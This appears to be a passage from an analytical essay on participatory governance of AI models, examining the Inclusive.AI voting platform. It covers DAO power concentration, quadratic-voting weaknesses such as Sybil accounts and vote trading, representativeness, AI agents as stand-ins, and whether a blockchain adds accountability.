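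Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, doubt that legal requirements are enough. They studied 22 documents about three American cases: a tool in Allegheny County that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment, a police surveillance program in Detroit, and Oakland's ordinance on surveillance technology. They argue that consultation so often changes little because of a "legibility trap." To prove that it has consulted people, an agency collects attendance counts, coded comments and compliance reports. Suggestions that are easy to record this way are kept, while demands not to use the system at all tend to be left out. A law that requires consultation also requires proof of it, so officials filter what people say in the same way.

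Pandey and Saxena report that a fully documented consultation in Detroit produced no change. They regard Oakland as a partial escape from the trap, though its law had an exception for "exigent circumstances" that Oakland's own organizers recognized as a loophole. They picked the cases to illustrate different forms of the trap and do not count Oakland's partial success against the theory, so it is hard to tell what evidence would count against it. They also study public agencies, not companies.

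Even so, they describe something that happens in Inclusive.AI. Some Global South participants complained about how close the nurse stood to the CEO, but the ballot had no place for that complaint, and the tally reduced their views to four percentages. The team kept the conversations and quoted the complaint in its paper, but a developer who looked only at the vote would miss it.

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, describes a similar loss in a project that gave participants much more say over the categories. Over two years, people from 30 community organizations helped improve an image model's pictures of public spaces. They produced 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Participants then compared pairs of images, and the researchers used majority voting to turn the comparisons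 into training data. People preferred the retrained model's pictures more often than the original's, but they frequently judged a pair to be neutral. Mushkani warns that a neutral answer can reflect real disagreement or a balanced trade-off, and that this information is lost if training treats the answer as a preference for one image.

Mushkani accepts that AI systems have to simplify, and considers the simplification legitimate if its scope is limited, the designers document their reasons and record dissent, and the people affected can have the categories revised. Inclusive.AI does fairly well at recording dissent, since the team has made its research data available. It does worse at documenting reasons and allowing revision, because the paper doesn't explain the choice of options and participants had no way to have the ballot revised.

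### From a winning option to a changed model

Suppose OpenAI had promised to "track and apply user preferences," the first choice in the Global South groups. Before engineers could build this, someone would have had to write a rule specifying which preferences count, whether users state them or the system infers them from past requests, how long the system stores them and whether users can refuse.

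The rule would also have to cover new users with no recorded preferences, and the vote does not settle what the nurse picture should show them. For other users, tracking could make the stereotype worse, since someone who had often chosen pictures of male CEOs would get more of them. Participants had foreseen some of these difficulties. Several worried that heavy personalization would narrow people's exposure to other cultures, or that companies would misuse personal data.

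The developer would then have to change the product, the model or both. A memory feature could store preferences, but getting the model to apply them sensibly might take further training. One option is Constitutional AI, in which a second AI system judges a model's answers against written principles and training rewards the answers that comply. Mushkani's case used examples instead, and needed 37,710 comparisons across 13,462 images. A ballot with four options doesn't supply detailed principles or enough examples.

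Finally, the developer would need to test the result. It could request the nurse picture hundreds of times for users with different histories and check the images against the rule. It should also show the images to the voters, who may have meant something different by "preferences" than the engineers did. Sharma's experiments stopped at the vote, so they can't show whether the option would have produced pictures that participants liked better.

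A blockchain doesn't close this gap, because the software that pays out a DAO's funds cannot retrain a model on a company's servers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two technologies, criticizes Inclusive.AI and similar projects for not meaningfully exploring what a blockchain could offer beyond "a vehicle for voting." The survey suggests keeping a permanent public record of the principles behind each model. It also describes a system in which developers put down a deposit and lose it if they can't prove that they trained the model as voters decided. Researchers are still working on such proofs, and a company could refuse the arrangement unless a law required it.

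Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, went further than Sharma's team could. In 2023, its Collective Constitutional AI project gathered views from about 1,000 Americans on the principles an AI system should follow, and trained an experimental model on the result. This showed that public input can be written into a document and used to train a model. The effect on Anthropic's products was small. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, report that the company adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models, despite acknowledging that the public's list overlapped little with its own. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, that principle encouraged respect for disability rights. Sharma hopes for this kind of change, but Anthropic decided which principle to adopt.

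OpenAI took a similar approach in August 2025, when it published a survey comparing the judgments of more than 1,000 people around the world with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company found that people largely agreed with the document. Where they did not, it chose which objections to accept and revised some passages. Because the Model Spec is public, outsiders can see whether the text has changed, but they have to test the models to find out whether their behavior has changed too.

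There is no comparable record for Inclusive.AI. Moats and Ganguly found signs that OpenAI had involved members of two other teams, Case Law for AI and Remesh, and possibly others, in its later work. The 2026 paper, which appeared more than two years after the team reported the nurse vote to OpenAI, mentions no resulting change to DALL·E. In it, Sharma and colleagues write that using the platform outside experiments could increase its impact.

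## Whether blockchain voting can be large, representative and equal

A platform that works for 177 people may not work for a company's hundreds of millions of users. To handle growth, Sharma and colleagues propose recording proposals and votes on a blockchain, where anyone can check them, and keeping the discussion on ordinary servers, which are faster and cheaper. This would also keep personal remarks off a permanent ledger. They cite the more than 13,000 DAOs operating by 2023 as a sign that the model can spread.

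### Discussion is harder to scale than voting

Storing millions of votes is easy with or without a blockchain, but discussion is hard to scale. If a million users talked in groups of 20, they would hold 50,000 separate conversations, and someone would have to turn these into a short list of options. The number of DAOs is weak evidence that this can be done, because it doesn't show how many people can usefully deliberate in one.

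OpenAI's call for proposals asked for experiments with at least 500 people, according to Moats and Ganguly. Inclusive.AI's two experiments had 291 participants in total. The shortfall is understandable because the team was recruiting blind people, who are harder to find than general internet users, but the platform is still untested at the size its funder wanted.

In their paper on political video, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge a "fundamental tension" between participatory decisions and the global, distributed nature of AI. They cite *Participation versus scale* (2024), by Young and colleagues, for this point, but think the challenge can be overcome.

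Moats and Ganguly doubt that the tension is inevitable. They draw on the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who questions the technology industry's assumption that a company must choose between caring for a few users and serving many automatically. A large system can respond to people's needs, and even a small meeting can be callous. Common Ground, another OpenAI-funded team, held video calls among three or four people with an AI facilitator. The Ubuntu-AI team proposed a "fractal" arrangement, in which different kinds of local discussion feed into a central one.

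These examples show that a large process can contain small conversations. Inclusive.AI already has small groups, and it could easily add up their votes even if there were 50,000 of them. But it has no way to carry an argument from one group to another, so a good objection raised in one would probably stay there.

A developer may not need millions of participants. A random sample of 500 people would usually estimate a percentage to within about 4 points, whether it came from a city or a continent. The way organizers choose those 500 matters more than adding more people.

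### Whom the participants represent

Sharma's team did not draw a random sample for the main experiment, and it recruited some participants through its own contacts. The participants were unusual. The team reports that 73% had at least a bachelor's degree, about 77% were under 35, and 52% used tools such as ChatGPT almost daily. It still says its groups reflect the "current demographic proportions" of blind users and people from the Global South, which is hard to believe because most adults in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan have no degree.

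Moats and Ganguly offer a better defense. Inclusive.AI was the only one of the ten projects that sought out groups who might get too little attention in a representative sample. They argue that consulting these groups, though not statistically representative, corrects a gap in political representation, because technology companies have tended to leave them out. A representative sample of 500 Americans might include only a handful of blind people, too few to show how their views differ from one another.

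The defense works better for finding problems than for choosing between options. If one blind participant explains that an image description omits something essential, the point is valid however the team found that person. But the 41% of tokens that blind participants put on adding tags came from only 18 people in one experimental group. Blind people who rarely use AI, perhaps because it works badly with their other software, were unlikely to be in the study and might have voted differently.

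Political representatives also usually have some accountability to the people they represent, and nobody had chosen these participants to speak for anyone else. Moats and Ganguly suggest that communities could choose representatives with a stake in the outcome. For Inclusive.AI, organizations of blind people could elect delegates, who would report back and could lose their seats. Delegates would bring their organizations' politics with them, but blind people outside the study would at least know who had spoken for them.

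### AI agents as stand-ins

Another way to include more people is to let software attend for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Their 746 participants came from the United States, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each participant tried three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities:

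- joining a discussion with four AI agents
- sending an agent to the discussion
- giving their views to a single AI system, which wrote the policy alone

On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. They rated the first two about equally fair. This is promising for people who lack the time to join every discussion, as blind users might if the same ones had to contest one answer after another. But participants who took part themselves debated with software rather than other people. When asked to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, they split evenly.

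The agents also created a new kind of inequality. In nearly 6,000 discussions on behalf of simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent pulled the result further toward its person's preferences if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those built on four other models. If Inclusive.AI used such agents, people with better software or shrewder instructions could have more influence over the discussion, even if everyone held the same number of tokens.

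In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) object to replacing participants with models at all. They reviewed 16 proposals and products for doing so, many of which were presented as ways to lower costs or make data more diverse. They noted that models reproduced minority views poorly, but accepted that better models might overcome this. Their deeper objection is that replacing human participants takes away their power to withhold information from the developer, complain, or walk out and tell a journalist.

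This objection applies only partly to the agents in the 2026 system, since a real person instructs each one, but it applies fully to the simulated people who made up the rest of each discussion. Sharma's proposal uses AI to question participants and perhaps to moderate, so it avoids the problem as long as the participants remain human. Sending an agent would also weaken one of Sharma's main reasons for discussion, that people learn from each other. In the 2026 study, participants' own budgets shifted by 15.4 percentage points when they took part themselves and 13.9 when an agent took part for them. The difference is small, but Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend using agents to add to human input, not to replace it.

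### Who holds power in working DAOs

Sharma documented the weaknesses of token voting before applying it to AI. In *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues (2023) examined ten DAOs. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has equal voting power and approaches 1 when one voter has it all. They also calculated the smallest number of voters who could together control a decision. The table shows seven of the ten DAOs.

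| DAO | Participation rate | Voters | Fewest who could control a decision | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompoundDAO | 1.8% | 2,483 | 15 | 0.98 |
| BitDAO | 1.3% | 284 | 6 | 0.96 |
| dxDAO | 5.8% | 278 | 1 | 0.99 |
| AssangeDAO | 12.3% | 1,066 | 50 | 0.84 |
| Bankless DAO | 43% | 3,234 | 268 | 0.70 |
| MolochDAO | 50.8% | 15 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Proof of Humanity | 8.8% | 3,086 | 1,448 | 0.05 |

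These figures count blockchain addresses, not people. One person may own several addresses, which would make power more concentrated than it looks. A single address may also vote on behalf of many people who have lent it their tokens.

Proof of Humanity, which gives each person one vote, became more equal over time, while several DAOs based on token wealth became less equal. But equal tokens do not produce equal influence when most people don't vote. When Sharma and colleagues also counted how often each member voted, Proof of Humanity's Gini coefficient rose from 0.05 to 0.73.

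A larger study, *Future of Algorithmic Organization* (Sharma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also found inequality, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.79 across 100 DAOs. If 20% of people share 80% of the tokens equally and the rest share the remainder equally, the coefficient is 0.6. The "unequal" condition in the Inclusive.AI experiments was therefore less unequal than the average DAO.

Power was more concentrated in DAOs with tradable tokens than in the others (p<0.001). The study's analysis that accounts for the type of DAO is hard to interpret, because the text describes an effect with p=0.807 as significant and one with p<0.001 as insignificant. Still, the simple comparison fits the explanation that wealthy members can buy influence.

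Inclusive.AI can avoid this problem by issuing tokens for a single ballot and forbidding their sale. Sharma and colleagues recommend tokens that members cannot transfer as one option for DAOs. Low turnout is harder to fix. Sharma's papers mention liquid democracy, in which voters can delegate their votes to someone else. *Unveiling the Impact of Delegated Voting on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* finds that delegation increases participation on complex or urgent proposals, but in the long term concentrates power and reduces engagement from both new and active voters. A busy blind user might delegate a vote to a well-known advocate, for example, and after a few years a handful of advocates could be deciding the outcomes.

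### False accounts and traded votes

Sharma and colleagues rely mainly on quadratic voting to limit the power of large token holders. The method has a serious weakness when people can open several accounts. A person who spends 400 tokens from one account gets 20 votes. If they instead spend 25 tokens from each of 16 accounts, they get 5 votes per account, for a total of 80. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

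Under quadratic voting, a person with 400 tokens can gain votes by splitting them among more accounts, up to 400 votes from 400 accounts with one token each. They would have the same number under weighted voting, where splitting tokens gains nothing. Quadratic voting therefore restrains only large holders who are honest or can't disguise their identity.

In the earlier example, two voters hold 400 tokens each and eight hold 25 each. Quadratic voting cuts the large holders' share of the votes from 80% to 50%. If each large holder splits their tokens evenly among 16 accounts, the two cast 160 votes against the others' 40, and their share returns to 80%. Every account then holds 25 tokens, so nobody looking at the ledger could tell the large holders' accounts from the small holders'.

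Equal distribution doesn't solve the problem if the platform gives tokens to each new account. Someone who signs up with two email addresses gets two full allotments and doubles their votes under either method. The researchers screened participants in the experiments, but a public version would need another way to prevent duplicate accounts.

Real people can also exploit the formula by cooperating. Suppose two voters each have 100 tokens to spend on a ballot with two questions, and each cares about a different one. If each voter spends everything on their own question, each question gets 10 votes. If they agree to spend 50 tokens on each question, both questions get about 14 votes. The trade works because the formula gives more votes to two people who spend 50 tokens each than to one person who spends 100. Putting several questions on one ballot would let people show how much they care about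 each, but would also make these trades possible.

Quadratic voting may also make bribery cheaper. *DAO Decentralization* (2023), by Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, explains that it amplifies the power of small accounts, which may cost less to bribe. Under token-weighted voting, a briber needs 16 holders of 25 tokens to match one holder of 400, but under quadratic voting four are enough. Small holders who take the vote seriously may demand more once their votes count for more, which would offset the saving. Participants with no financial stake in how an image generator draws a nurse might sell their votes cheaply, although few people would have a reason to buy them. More people would want to buy votes on political content or medical advice.

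Finally, *Balancing Power in Decentralized Governance* (2025) shows that quadratic voting works best when voters have complete information, but can do worse than ordinary token voting when they don't. The rising cost of extra votes can discourage better-informed people from using what they know. A blind software tester who had found that one option would break screen readers would likewise struggle to outvote people who hadn't noticed the problem.

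### Identity checks and random panels

Sharma and colleagues suggest countering false accounts with checks such as biometrics or physical identity documents. These would stop most people from voting twice but would not prevent vote trading or bribery, which involve real people with one account each.

Identity checks also conflict with anonymity, which Sharma's team considers one of the advantages of DAOs. About 16% of participants in the main experiment declined to state their political affiliation, and most of them came from the Global South, where doing so can be dangerous. These participants might refuse to send a passport to a platform that also records their opinions on political speech.

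A partial solution is for one organization to check that a person is eligible and issue an anonymous voting credential, which is all the voting platform sees. That organization must still keep its records safe and resist pressure to link them to votes. Another possibility is a membership list, which Gitcoin's guide to quadratic voting mentions alongside government ID. An association of blind people could vouch for its members without sending their documents to an AI company, but this would leave out blind people who had never joined.

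For future work, Sharma and colleagues also propose a "governance jury," a rotating panel of randomly chosen participants, so that no clique can keep control. This is probably their most useful suggestion. A panel of 100 can discuss a question properly, and its members take part because they were selected, not merely because an answer annoyed them. They also serve only briefly, which gives anyone who wants to bribe them little time to find them.

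But a random draw still needs identity checks, because if false accounts make up 30% of the list it draws from, they will fill about 30% of the seats. It can also miss small groups. If 1% of a model's users are blind, a panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including no blind person. The organizers could reserve seats, but they would have to decide which groups deserve them, just as they would with extra tokens. People with little money or free time are likely to decline to serve unless the organizers pay them.

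A panel of this kind hardly needs tokens. Once the organizers have verified 100 people, they can give each person one vote, which largely removes the problems of concentrated holdings and split accounts.

### What a blockchain adds

The main attraction of blockchain voting is that participants don't have to trust the company to report the vote honestly, which would be valuable to people who already suspect that developers will ignore them.

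Inclusive.AI provides less of this protection than the description of its votes as "on-chain" suggests. According to Sharma and colleagues, the platform runs on a blockchain called Optimism, which holds the voting tokens, but participants vote through Snapshot. In the study of ten DAOs, Sharma and colleagues class Snapshot as off-chain voting because the blockchain does not carry it out. Each voter's wallet signature still makes a vote difficult to forge. But *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) warns that off-chain voting can depend on databases that are not tamper-proof, and that an organization may fail to honor the result.

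An ordinary ballot could offer much the same assurance. An independent auditor could check who was eligible, give each voter a random code, and publish every code with its vote. Voters could look up their own codes, and anyone could add up the totals. Several organizations could keep copies of the list so no one could change it unnoticed. Participants would have to trust the auditor to admit the right people, but a blockchain requires the same trust, because its records don't show whether an account belongs to a real, eligible person.

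Both systems are vulnerable to vote buying if voters can prove how they voted, because a buyer can then check that a bribe worked. A secret ballot prevents this. Sharma and colleagues mention "confidential DAOs," which encrypt their records, as a way to protect privacy. Encryption would also deter vote buying, but only if voters could not decrypt their own votes and show them to a buyer.

The experiments can't show whether the blockchain is worth its complexity. All four groups in each experiment used the same platform, and none used an ordinary online ballot, so the high ratings for trust may have nothing to do with the blockchain. A blockchain would be easiest to justify for a vote shared by several companies and by users in many countries, who might not agree on any auditor, and much harder to justify for a vote that one company runs about its own model.

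In either case, the company still controls the model. Even DAOs often depend on outsiders once a vote is over. In KrauseHouse, a sports DAO, Sharma and colleagues found that about 75% of proposals needed a third party to act after the vote. Every proposal about an AI model needs one too, namely the developer. The researchers also found many DAO proposals whose status was unknown after the vote, and called for tools to track each proposal from its start until after the vote. For an AI vote, a public web page would be enough, provided someone other than the developer checked its accuracy.
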